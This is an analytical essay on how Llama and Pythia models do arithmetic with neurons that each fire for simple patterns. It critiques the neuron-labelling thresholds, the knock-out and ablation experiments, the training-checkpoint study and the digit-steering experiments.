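Range neurons are the usual example but not the most common type in this set. In Llama-3-8B, result patterns are about twice as common as result ranges, and result remainders are about one and a half times as common. These three types rank in the same order for code and word problems. In the smallest model, result remainders rank first.

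The counts are only a rough guide. One neuron can belong to several families, and Naganna and colleagues elsewhere report 784 neurons in Llama-3-8B's shared addition circuit, 594 of them labelled, so the 808 result patterns can't all be distinct neurons from that circuit. The 808 may be a count of labels, in which case a neuron with both ".6." and ".64" counts twice, or the patterns may come from a larger set of neurons.

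Pattern neurons may also be the most common family partly because of how the families are defined. There are 1,330 possible digit templates but only 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, so a neuron has more chances to match a pattern. Neurons that detect the last digit also count as pattern neurons. Moving them to the modulo family might change the ranking, but the published counts don't separate them from other pattern neurons.

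The difference between results and operands depends less on these choices. About 79 per cent of the family assignments in Llama-3-8B concern the result, compared with 76 per cent in the 3B model and 56 per cent in the 1B model. Only 22 of the roughly 2,300 assignments in Llama-3-8B concern one exact result. There should be many more of these if the late layers had a separate neuron for each answer.

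## How a neuron gets its label, and how far to trust it

Counts like these depend on an automatic procedure that Nikankin and colleagues wrote to match neurons with heuristics. It gave at least one label to 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. How strongly this supports the bag of heuristics depends on how hard it is for a neuron to get a label.

### The procedure step by step

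The procedure compares one neuron with one heuristic at a time, separately for each operator:

1. Run the model on every problem with operands from 0 to 300 and record the neuron's activation at the "=". This gives a grid with one operand on each axis.
2. If the heuristic is about the result, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. For "1 + 150 =" and "2 + 149 =", this is the logit of "151" both times. Skip this step if the heuristic is about an operand.
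3. List all problems that fit the heuristic. Their number is $k$.
4. List the $k$ problems with the highest values on the grid.
5. Count the problems that are on both lists and divide by $k$. The neuron gets the label if this score is at least 0.6.

If $H$ is the set of problems that fit the heuristic and $T_k$ the neuron's top $k$ problems, the score is

$$s = \frac{|H \cap T_k|}{k}, \qquad k = |H|.$$

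A neuron gets every label for which it passes.

Step 2 also handles negative activations, since a negative activation times a negative logit for the right answer gives a positive product. The published pseudocode doesn't specify whether step 4 ranks problems by activation or by absolute activation, which matters for operand heuristics. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, say the ranking uses absolute values. The difference could be large, since one of the clearest neurons in their plots has activations from about −5 to 2.

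Take the heuristic "first operand 0 to 50" for addition, which is one of the labels of neuron 16/10226. There are 301 × 301 = 90,601 additions on the grid, and 51 × 301 = 15,351 of them fit. A neuron therefore gets the label if at least 9,211 of its top 15,351 problems have a first operand of 50 or less. (Nikankin and colleagues don't give these numbers, but they follow from the definitions.)

A threshold of 0.6 allows a neuron to miss up to 40 per cent of the problems that fit its heuristic, or 6,140 of 15,351. Because both lists have the same length, the top 15,351 for such a neuron must also contain 6,140 problems that don't fit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their heuristics have low recall, meaning that the neuron doesn't fire on problems where it should. Their example is a neuron that fires for most even first operands but not for 226 − 68.

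### One threshold for very different patterns

If a neuron's activations were unrelated to a heuristic, its top $k$ problems would be a random sample of the grid, and its expected score would be the heuristic's share of all problems. That share is 17 per cent for "first operand 0 to 50" and 50 per cent for "first operand even", so a threshold of 0.6 is a much weaker test for the even-number heuristic.

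The table repeats this calculation for five addition heuristics. The last column shows how many standard deviations must separate a neuron's average activation on problems that fit the heuristic from its average on other problems to reach 0.6. This assumes that the activations (or, for results, the products from step 2) are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| Heuristic | Problems that fit ($k$) | Needed in top $k$ | Expected by chance | Separation needed |
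|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operand even | 45,451 | 27,271 | 50% | 0.5 |
| First operand 0 to 50 | 15,351 | 9,211 | 17% | 1.6 |
| Result ends in 8 | 9,060 | 5,436 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Result 150 to 180 | 5,146 | 3,088 | 5.7% | 2.2 |
| Result exactly 158 | 159 | 96 | 0.2% | 3.4 |

A neuron with a slight preference for even numbers gets a label, while one with a much clearer preference for results ending in 8 may not. This affects comparisons between types. Naganna and colleagues, who use the same procedure and threshold, found very few neurons for one exact result, but the test is strictest for exact results, so a neuron with only a moderate preference for a single answer would not be counted.

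The weak test for even numbers can also produce labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires strongly only when the first operand is a multiple of 4, and its lower activations on all other problems are random. Of the 301 first operands, 151 are even and 76 are multiples of 4. The neuron's top 45,451 problems include every problem with one of those 76 operands. The remaining places, enough for 75 operands, are filled at random by problems with the other 225 operands, a third of which are even. That adds the equivalent of 25 even operands, for a score of 101/151, or 0.67. The neuron would get the label "first operand even" although it responds no differently to 2 than to 3. By contrast, a neuron that fires only for first operands from 0 to 25 would score 0.55 on "0 to 50" and fail.

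Some heuristics are so common that no neuron can fail. A neuron's top $k$ problems leave out $N - k$ of the $N$ problems on the grid, so it can miss at most that many of the problems that fit, and

$$s \ge 1 - \frac{N-k}{k} = 2 - \frac{N}{k}.$$

This is at least 0.6 whenever the heuristic fits more than about 71 per cent of all problems. About three quarters of products are even, so every multiplication neuron should get the label "even result". In division, 90,001 of the 90,300 problems have a result from 0 to 100, so every division neuron should get the label for that range. But Nikankin and colleagues show a multiplication neuron and a division neuron with no label, so their code probably differs from the published description.

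Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to calibrate the threshold against, so they estimated by hand how many wrong labels a lower threshold would add and how many right ones a higher threshold would lose. They chose 0.6 as a compromise but don't report the estimated error rates. No single threshold can be equally strict for a pattern that fits half the grid and one that fits 159 problems. A simple correction would be to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. The 0.6 threshold would then become 0.52 for "first operand 0 to 50" but only 0.20 for "first operand even".

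### Testing many heuristics on each neuron

The procedure gives each neuron many chances to get a label. For addition, the 83 combinations of divisor and remainder can apply to either operand or to the result. Each operand also has 487 digit templates that fit at least one number from 0 to 300, and the result has 850 that fit at least one sum. If Nikankin and colleagues tested every template, that makes 2,073 heuristics, not counting ranges.

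Even with so many tests, success by luck is unlikely for all but the narrowest heuristics, because the lists are so long. If a neuron's activations were random, its score for "first operand even" would almost always be within one percentage point of 50 per cent.

The more serious problem is that activations, unlike random values, tend to change smoothly or periodically with the operands, and a large set of templates will contain something that resembles almost any such pattern. If a neuron's activation simply grows with the first operand, its top 301 problems are exactly those with a first operand of 300, so it gets the label "300" with a perfect score. It also gets a perfect score for "250 to 300" and 0.99 for the digit pattern "2..". Yet the neuron roughly measures the first operand's size rather than detecting any range or digit.

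The procedure can't detect this because the length of the neuron's list changes with the heuristic. It sets no threshold for which activations count as firing, so it can't determine where a range ends. Neuron 16/10226, for example, has the labels "first operand 0 to 50" and "first operand 0 to 100". It could fire strongly up to 50 and weakly up to 100, or its activation could fall steadily up to 300.

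An obvious control would be to run the procedure on randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Labelling 91 per cent of the important neurons would be impressive if 30 per cent of the random ones also got a label, but would mean little if 85 per cent did. Nikankin and colleagues report no such figure. Naganna and colleagues ran permutation tests, but these concern whether a neuron's labels agree between symbols, code and word problems.

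### Result labels without a result detector

A further weakness of labels about the result is that a neuron can get one even if its activation is the same for every problem. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly 2 on every addition, and its output vector favours the numbers from 240 to 270. After the multiplication in step 2, the highest values on the grid belong to the problems with answers from 240 to 270, so the neuron gets the label for that range with a perfect score. But it raises the logit of "254" just as much for 3 + 4 as for 127 + 127, so it doesn't help the model find the answer.

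Few neurons of this kind should be among the top 200 in a layer, because patching has an effect only if the neuron's activation differs between the two problems. But the two problems in Nikankin and colleagues' running example, 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, have different operators. A neuron that is active for every subtraction and inactive for every addition could therefore rank as important, and its output vector alone would determine its result labels. The same could happen, to a lesser degree, with a neuron that responds mainly to one operand.

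One can check this for an individual neuron by looking at its activations before the multiplication. Neuron 24/12439 passes this check, since its raw activations are high for differences between 150 and 180. It would help to know how many of the full set of 3,200 neurons keep their result label when the procedure skips step 2.

### Neurons with no readable pattern

The 9 per cent of neurons without a label amount to nearly 290 for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues inspected some of them, found no clear patterns, and gave four examples. The ten number tokens that neuron 27/4900 favours most for multiplication include 257, 270, 287, 290, 409, 439, 451, 454 and 470. These look like two loose clusters, a pattern that none of the templates describes. Neuron 19/12469 favours 2, 3, 4 and 5 along with 333, 344, 444, 445 and 456.

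Nikankin and colleagues suggest that unlabelled neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics, but represent something people don't yet understand. That is possible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because neither a labelled nor an unlabelled neuron could then be evidence against it. They also propose looking for a definition of heuristics that doesn't depend on human judgement.

### 66 of 320 neurons

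Du and colleagues got a very different result using top-activation matching with their own heuristics. They selected the 320 neurons with the largest patching effects on addition in layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B. Setting all of these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect. But only 66 of the 320 selected neurons, about 21 per cent, matched at least one heuristic at the threshold of 0.6.

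This is only a loose replication. Du and colleagues used just 30 heuristics, one for each possible digit in the ones, tens and hundreds place of the result. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, to even results or to any property of an operand would count as unmatched. In Naganna and colleagues' counts for addition, result patterns of all kinds make up only 35 per cent of the assignments in Llama-3-8B. The 0.6 threshold is also strict for patterns defined by a single digit. The problems also differed, with operands and sums up to 999, and Du and colleagues describe matching by activations alone, without multiplying by the logits of the answers. The 21 per cent therefore doesn't contradict the 91 per cent, but the contrast shows how much the share of labelled neurons depends on the list of heuristics.

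In their second, more informative experiment, they trained a linear classifier for each digit position to predict that digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons. With 8,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, accuracy was above 90 per cent for every position, compared with roughly 10 per cent for guessing. So the activations contained nearly complete information about the digits, although matching assigned a digit to only a fifth of the neurons.

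The two results are compatible because a classifier can combine neurons that are individually ambiguous. For example, four neurons could each have an activation of +1 for five of the ten possible last digits and −1 for the other five, with a different combination for every digit. A linear classifier could then read the last digit from them without error. But the top tenth of each neuron's problems would be spread over five digits, so its score for any one of them would be about 0.2 and it would get no label. A list of top problems also leaves out most of the information in moderate and negative activations.

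Du and colleagues also measured how well individual neurons separate one last digit from the others, dividing the difference between the average activations by their combined spread. The neurons the classifier weighted most heavily separated the digits best, and the average separation fell as lower-ranked neurons were included. This suggests that neurons vary in how clearly they represent a digit, with no natural cutoff between those that do and those that don't.

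A classifier of this kind is a probe, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. The answer is already readable from the residual stream in these layers, and neurons that merely react to it would also help the classifier. Du and colleagues tested separately whether the model uses the information, by steering its answers. For subtraction, even 640 neurons were not enough for 90 per cent accuracy, and Du and colleagues suspect that subtraction needs a different set of heuristics.

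### Better ways to score a label

Labelling neurons in other kinds of network raises similar problems. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 metrics for judging whether a description fits a neuron. In one of their examples, a neuron fires for pictures of pets, but "animal" fits the pictures that activate it most as well as "pet" does, because every pet is an animal. To test whether the metrics catch such errors, they took descriptions that fit and either removed half of the matching inputs or added as many random ones. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The share of top-activating inputs that fit the description, a very common metric, never fell when they added random inputs. Only five metrics passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow.

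Nikankin and colleagues' score passes these tests because its two lists have the same length, which makes it equal to the F1 score. But passing only requires the score to fall, while a label depends on whether it falls below 0.6. For the neuron that detects multiples of 4, replacing "multiple of 4" with "even" lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, so the neuron still gets the broader label. Oikarinen and colleagues also compare all descriptions with the same set of active inputs, but in Nikankin and colleagues' method the set changes with every heuristic.

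Correlation needs no cut-off because it uses every activation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and the share of top-activating inputs 0.67. According to them, metrics like correlation do better because dividing activations into high and low loses information. These were not arithmetic neurons, but the explanation is consistent with what Du and colleagues found.

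Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing a description on data that weren't used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types and assigned their labels on the same grid, but one could easily check the labels on operands from 301 to 499. If a neuron labeled as responding to first operands ending in 8 doesn't also fire for 308 and 418, its label is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the patterns don't depend on this way of matching. *Modular Arithmetic* groups neurons by digit position, using a score that takes all activations into account. The researchers looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, and many had clear patterns like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe. *Modular Arithmetic* calls this finding preliminary and interprets the neurons differently, as possible parts of circuits that each compute one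 digit of the answer.

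## How many weak neurons combine into one answer

A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 can't distinguish 158 from 168, so it can't determine the answer alone, however accurately it is labelled. Nikankin and colleagues claim that many such neurons produce the answer together. Each problem fits several unrelated heuristics, each neuron slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, and the increases add up until that answer ranks first. They write that this "unordered combination" explains most of the model's accuracy on arithmetic, so something else may explain the rest.

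### Where the order matters

The word "unordered" best describes the last step of the computation. A logit is a sum with one term per component, so it doesn't matter whether a neuron in layer 24 or one in layer 31 adds its term first. Order does matter in column subtraction, because you need to know whether you borrowed before you can write the tens digit.

The earlier steps happen in order. The first MLP layer adds numerical properties to each operand, attention copies the operands to the "=" by layer 16, and only then can a neuron respond to both. Indirect heuristics add another stage. Neuron 16/360, for example, fires when the second operand ends in 8 and can contribute to the answer only through later neurons. Three neurons from *Modular Arithmetic* fit this order. Neuron 15/425 fires when the second operand ends in 2, neuron 17/232 when the first operand has a 0 in the tens place, and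 neuron 21/2862 when the result ends in 6.

Nikankin and colleagues don't trace which indirect neurons supply which direct ones, so the bag may be more organised than its name suggests. But if the claim allows too much organisation, it fits anything. The forum post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defines heuristics as simple functions in each layer whose outputs later layers use, and its author concedes that almost any computation can be decomposed this way if the bag is big enough. Even a circuit of logic gates that adds numbers exactly would qualify as a bag of heuristics. One commenter suggested limits that would make the idea testable, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it.

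The claim about arithmetic is narrower. It ties heuristics to single neurons, describes their patterns in advance, and predicts which problems the model should get wrong when particular neurons are removed.

### 226 − 68 by elimination

Nikankin and colleagues show one neuron for results from 150 to 180 and another for results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 meet both conditions. A third heuristic, for results with a 5 in the tens place, would leave only 158.

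That third heuristic is hard to compute because the tens digit of the result depends on whether there is a borrow. The operands have a 2 and a 6 in the tens place, so the result has a 6 there without a borrow and a 5 with one. A neuron for that digit therefore has to depend on the operands' last digits too, or on a fairly precise estimate of the result's size.

Ranges could do the same job. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 8, so a last digit and a range of ten numbers always determine the answer. The model wouldn't need a neuron with such a narrow range. If one neuron covers 150 to 180 and another covers 130 to 160, only the numbers from 150 to 160 fit both, and 158 is the only one that ends in 8.

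### 226 − 68 by adding scores

Elimination is only an illustration, because the model never removes a candidate. Its neurons add to the scores of some tokens and leave the others in the running. Suppose that three neurons fire for 226 − 68 and raise the logits of fitting numbers by the following amounts, which are invented:

| Token | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
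| 158 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 178 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 155 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 258 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The token "158" ranks first by a small margin. If the model chose among the numbers from 0 to 999 and all other influences were equal, softmax would give "158" a probability of 0.9 per cent. With ten neurons of each kind instead of one, the totals would be 24 for "158" and 18 for "168" and "178", and the probability of "158" would be 99 per cent. Many small increases can therefore give "158" a high probability even though no neuron singles it out.

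Adding scores also tolerates errors better than elimination does. Under elimination, a single rule that wrongly excluded 158 would make the right answer impossible. In the table, if a neuron wrongly adds 0.5 to "168", "158" still leads by 2.4 to 2.3, but if it adds 0.7, the model answers 168.

Only the differences between logits affect the model's choice of answer. The range neuron in this example raises the logits of "158" and "168" equally, so it helps to rule out 258 but not 168. Real neurons don't raise all the logits in their range equally. Neuron 31/9208, for instance, favours 254 most and the other numbers in the 250s slightly less, so it also affects the choice within its range.

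The example also shows why accuracy is a coarse measure of what neurons contribute, since it changes only when the correct answer loses its lead. With ten neurons of each kind, "158" leads "168" by 6. Removing nine of the ten tens-digit neurons cuts that lead to 0.6, but the answer is still 158. Removing the tenth produces a three-way tie between 158, 168 and 178.

### Removing one heuristic at a time

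Nikankin and colleagues tested the claim on Llama3-8B with two knock-out experiments. In the first, they took one heuristic at a time, such as "first operand even", and set the activations of all neurons with that label to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model had solved. They repeated this for about 35 heuristics in division, about 60 in addition and up to about 90 in multiplication. Their definitions allow roughly 2,000 heuristics for addition, so the experiment either covers only some of them or groups several together.

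The table gives the average accuracy after a knock-out.

| Operator | Problems that fit | Other problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| − | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| × | 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| ÷ | 78% | 91% | 13 points |

Nikankin and colleagues report that accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent. This doesn't quite match the table, which implies a fall of about 25 points from 95, or 30 from 100. One would expect accuracy to start at 100 per cent, since they used only problems that the model had solved.

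The last column is the most informative. Zeroing changes the network in the same way for both sets of problems, so general damage should affect them about equally. The difference between them reflects damage tied to the pattern itself, which is large for addition and subtraction but modest for multiplication.

A neuron for results between 150 and 180 barely activates when the result is 40, so setting it to zero in that case changes almost nothing. The experiment therefore partly confirms again that neurons fire where their labels predict. It also shows that these neurons influence the answer, which their firing patterns alone could not establish.

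Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still solves most problems that fit a heuristic after that heuristic's neurons are removed. Some neurons do not activate on every problem that fits their label, so removing them has no effect on the problems they miss. Each problem also fits several heuristics, so the remaining ones still support the right answer. The second reason is what one would expect from a sum of many small terms, but any other redundant mechanism would also keep working.

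Because many neurons have several labels, the knock-outs also overlap. Neuron 31/9208 has the result labels "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and ".5.", so it would be removed in the knock-out for each one. Removing it as a ".5." neuron could lower the model's accuracy on problems with the answer 264, which has no 5 in the tens place but lies in both of the neuron's ranges. Such overlaps may explain some of the 9 to 14 points that the model lost on problems that didn't fit the removed heuristic. They also mean that adding up the separate drops wouldn't show how much of the model's accuracy the heuristics explain.

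### Removing the neurons for one problem

In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues started from a problem instead of a heuristic. For each problem the model had solved, they listed the heuristics that fit its operands and its correct result. For 226 − 68, the list would include "first operand even", "result 150 to 180" and "result ends in 8". They then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a fixed number per layer, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those whose heuristics did not fit the problem.

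Removing the fitting neurons did far more damage. The researchers saw this contrast in Llama3-8B, where they removed up to 80 neurons per layer (1,280 over 16 layers), and in Llama3-70B, where they removed up to 160. It also appeared in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, but the effect was weaker than in Llama3-70B. The researchers suggest that size and more modern training gave Llama3-70B a more developed bag of heuristics.

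This experiment gives stronger evidence than the first that neurons combine to produce the answer, because it removes several kinds of support at once. It also shows that one can use the labels to predict, from the operands and the answer alone, which of the model's arithmetic neurons matter for a given problem.

But the control is weaker than it could be. The fitting neurons are those with the highest matching scores, while the control neurons are chosen at random, so the two groups differ in how clean their patterns are as well as in whether they fit the problem. Many control neurons will also barely activate on it. A stricter comparison would remove neurons that are just as active on 226 − 68 but have labels that don't fit it.

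A further difficulty is that the labels for results depend partly on the neuron's output vector, so a neuron labelled "result 150 to 180" tends to raise the logit of "158" on this problem. Removing many such neurons should lower that logit however the model worked out the answer.

Measuring logits would test the "bag" idea better than measuring accuracy. If heuristics contribute independently, removing two groups of neurons together should reduce the logit lead of "158" over "168" by the sum of the reductions from removing each group alone. Accuracy can't test this. If the lead is 6 and each group contributes 4, removing either group leaves the answer unchanged and removing both makes it wrong, even though the contributions are additive.

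### Damage from zeroing

Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness with mean ablation, but when they knocked out neurons by heuristic, they set activations to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network component, and describes repeating the main tests with mean ablation as a check. The same check would suit the arithmetic experiments.

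Zeroing neurons can make them look more necessary than they are, because it can disturb later layers and, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns, make the model's output noisy. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to get good performance.

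Mean ablation can still cause problems of this kind. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any change to an internal component creates a combination of activations that the model would never produce. It also distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing" it, or replacing it with misleading information. For example, if neuron 24/12439 is silent for all results outside 150 to 180, silencing it on 226 − 68 gives later layers the same signal as a result outside that range. This would supply false evidence against the correct answer, 158, as well as remove evidence for it.

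Some of the main findings still hold when neurons' activations are replaced with their averages instead of zeros. Naganna and colleagues used this method, called mean ablation, on neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter in all three of their problem formats. Ablating only these neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect. In the reverse test, they kept only these neurons in the later layers. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached that of the full model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, but it improved more slowly for multiplication and division. These results confirm that the set of neurons matters, but not that each heuristic within it does what its label implies.

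A much smaller set may be enough within a single layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a test that zeroed all but 28 of the neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model still solved 86 per cent of additions, compared with 95 per cent when intact. The failures were concentrated among larger numbers, and the researchers suspect that they missed some of the neurons involved. All the other layers worked normally, so the 86 per cent can't be attributed to the 28 neurons alone. Measuring their contribution would require comparing that figure with the model's accuracy when the whole layer is zeroed.

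All knock-out experiments also share a weakness, because a calculation can break in many ways. A wrong answer after removing 1,000 neurons is less specific evidence than a particular wrong answer that someone predicted, so Du and colleagues tried to steer the model to chosen errors.

### Why some answers are wrong

The bag of heuristics should also explain the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Too few neurons might have heuristics that fit the problem, or there might be enough such neurons, but their activations or output vectors might give the correct answer too little support. To test these explanations, they compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong.

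The first explanation, a shortage of heuristics, failed because on average more heuristic neurons fit the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right. To test the second, that the heuristics promote the correct answer too weakly, the researchers multiplied each heuristic neuron's activation by the logit that its output vector gives the correct answer, and summed the products. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model solved. They conclude that weak promotion causes most failures.

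A slight difference between two groups of 50 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The groups may also contain different mixes of operators. If both were random samples from all problems with operands up to 300, the accuracy and number of problems for each operator imply that divisions would account for more than half of the wrong answers but less than two fifths of the right ones. Very broad division heuristics, such as "result 0 to 100", fit almost every division. Either difference between the groups could therefore come partly from the different mix of operators. Comparing solved and failed problems within a single operator would rule this out.

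The measurement also leaves out the competing answers. Suppose the correct answer is "158" and the neurons give it a total of 10. The model would still get the problem wrong if "168" reached 11. On another problem with the same answer, a total of 9 would be enough if no other token exceeded 8. Explaining an error therefore also requires the wrong token's total.

Even a large difference would be only weak evidence of heuristics in particular. The late MLP layers produce the answer, so whenever the model fails, they have probably given the correct token too little support relative to another. The same would happen in these layers if the network ran an algorithm imprecisely. Errors that one could predict from the labels would be more useful evidence, for example if the model tends to answer 168 where its tens-digit neurons are weak but its range and last-digit neurons are strong.

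Naganna and colleagues found evidence that the necessary neurons are present when the model fails. They took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activations came from a run that reached the right answer, so copying them may simply have transferred that answer.

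### Heuristics over the course of training

The heuristics in a finished model might have replaced an earlier method. To look for one, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved and published throughout training. They started with the copy from step 23,000, the earliest with what they considered good arithmetic performance, and examined one every 10,000 steps up to the final copy at step 143,000.

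The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had the same label at earlier training steps rose gradually over training. This need not mean that each neuron developed gradually, because the share would also rise smoothly if every neuron acquired its pattern abruptly but at a different time. The threshold for labels matters too, because a neuron whose match improves from 0.55 to 0.65 counts as new although little has changed. And if a heuristic moved from one neuron to another, the method would count the first neuron's heuristic as lost, even if the model used the same rule throughout.

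The intermediate copies also contained heuristic neurons that were absent from the final model or had different labels there. To see how important these were, Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness twice for each copy, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those it shared with the final model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' total effect. The researchers took this as a sign that the other heuristics gradually become less important.

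The average combines very different stages of training, though. Shortly before the end, most heuristic neurons are the final ones, so the shared neurons are bound to explain nearly everything. The test is much more demanding at 23,000 steps, so the figure for that step is better evidence of continuity than the average. The 79 per cent is also a share of the heuristic neurons' combined effect, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's arithmetic they explain.

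For the last test, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the problem-by-problem knock-out in every copy, using 50 correctly solved problems per operator. They removed 5, 10 or 25 fitting neurons per layer, and separately removed random heuristic neurons for comparison. Removing the fitting neurons reduced accuracy much more at every stage, and removing 25 per layer (450 in total over the 18 layers from layer 14 on) brought it close to zero. On their project page, they conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely. The test is evidence against a mechanism that could produce answers without these neurons, but it can't detect an earlier calculation that relies on them to turn its result into a token.

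Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that language models acquire a hierarchy of shortcuts for multiplication, from simple to increasingly complex, rather than learning the algorithm. The Pythia study is compatible with such a hierarchy but doesn't test it, since a rising share of final neurons doesn't show whether the simpler heuristics came first.

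Pythia-6.9B is also poorly suited to this purpose, because even after training it gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. The study therefore tracks the development of whatever produces the model's few correct answers. A similar study of a model as accurate as Llama3-8B could give different results.

The measurements leave out the first 23,000 steps, about 16 per cent of training. The model went from no arithmetic to its early level of skill during that time, so an initial phase of pure memorisation, for example, could have begun and ended before the first measurement. Small networks trained only on arithmetic sometimes switch suddenly from memorised answers to a general method, and a study that begins after the model can already do some arithmetic could miss such a switch.

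## Steering the answer, and whether word problems and code use the same neurons

Breaking a model's arithmetic is much easier than controlling it. Du and colleagues eliminated nearly all correct additions in Llama3-8B by zeroing 320 neurons, but a damaged model can get 120 + 16 wrong in hundreds of ways. Making it answer 137 is a stricter test, because researchers have to know which neurons support a final 6 and which support a final 7. Replacing the 6 with a random wrong digit would produce a 7 only one time in nine on average.

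### Turning 136 into 137

Du and colleagues used the weights of their digit classifiers to rank the 320 neurons by their importance for each digit. They first zeroed up to 50 of the top neurons for one digit in a given place. Accuracy fell sharply on problems whose answers had that digit in that place, and only mildly on the others. They attribute the smaller drop to superposition, in which one neuron helps represent several properties.

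To change a digit, they edited the activations in two steps:

1. Set the 50 top neurons for the old digit to zero.
2. Set the 50 top neurons for the new digit to their average activation on problems whose answers have that digit.

Averaged over all digit pairs, the edit worked in 81.4 per cent of cases for the ones place and 68.1 per cent for the tens. For the hundreds it worked in only 39.0 per cent, even with 100 neurons per digit. It rarely worked on sums below 200, which it moved to another hundred in about 2 per cent of cases. Only 4 per cent of additions with operands and sums up to 999 have a sum below 200, so the classifier may have had too few examples to find the right neurons.

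Du and colleagues describe success as an answer that fits the new pattern, such as any number ending in 7. They don't report separately how often the other digits stayed the same, so 136 could have become 147 in some successful cases.

The result also shows only that certain neurons push the output towards a certain digit. It doesn't show how they come to fire for the right problems, which is the other half of what a heuristic neuron is supposed to do. The same edit would work just as well if the model computed the last digit by an exact procedure and then used these neurons to turn it into a token.

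### Some digits are easier to reach than others

The success rates for the ones place vary widely. The table shows them for every change from or to 0.

| Other digit | From 0 to this digit | From this digit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 29.9% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 37.4% | 70.8% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 69.3% |
| 7 | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 94.2% |
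| 9 | 93.4% | 99.4% |

Du and colleagues noticed that the edit often fails when the digits differ by 4 or 5. They guess that this is related to a helical representation of numbers, in which the last digits lie on a circle. Their full table supports a circle rather than a line, because 9 and 0 behave like neighbours. The average success rate is 96 per cent for digits one step apart on the circle, 93 for two steps, 78 for three, 68 for four and 62 for five.

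Distance can't fully explain the success rates, because it is the same in both directions, yet changing a 4 to a 0 works in 78.8 per cent of cases and changing a 0 to a 4 in 29.9 per cent. The success rate also varies with the new digit, averaging 93.6 per cent for changes to a 3 but 59.2 per cent for changes to a 4. The decline with distance doesn't require a circular algorithm, because neurons that fire for results ending in 6, 7 or 8 would also make it easier to turn a 6 into a 7 than into a 1.

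Changing the tens digit succeeds more often when the old and new digits are both even or both odd (77 per cent on average) than when one is even and the other odd (61 per cent), even though the digits in mixed pairs are closer together on average. Changing a 3 to a 1 worked in 90.4 per cent of cases, but changing a 2 to a 1 worked in only 76.8 per cent. A representation that repeats every 20 numbers would produce this pattern, because it gives 10 and 30 the same position and 20 a different one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a signal with a period of 20, among several others, in Llama-3.1-8B.

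### When the edit fails

Du and colleagues list five failures for an easy change, from 0 to 2, and five for a hard one, from 0 to 4. For the hard change, the model still gave the correct answer in four of the five, such as 560 + 350 = 910, apparently because the edit was too weak to outweigh the remaining support for the right answer. For the easy change, the model gave no numerical answer in three of the five, which looks more like general damage.

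Adding neurons that respond to the operands' last digits helped with five of the hardest changes. The success rate rose from 29.9 to 32.4 per cent for changes from 0 to 4, and from 21.9 to 35.3 per cent for changes from 9 to 4. This fits the idea that operand neurons feed into the result neurons, though most of the gains were small.

The method also corrected 213 of 388 problems on which the model had got the last digit wrong. In those cases, steering a few dozen neurons was enough to make the right answer the model's top choice. Du and colleagues had to supply the correct digit, though, so a model couldn't use the method to fix its own mistakes.

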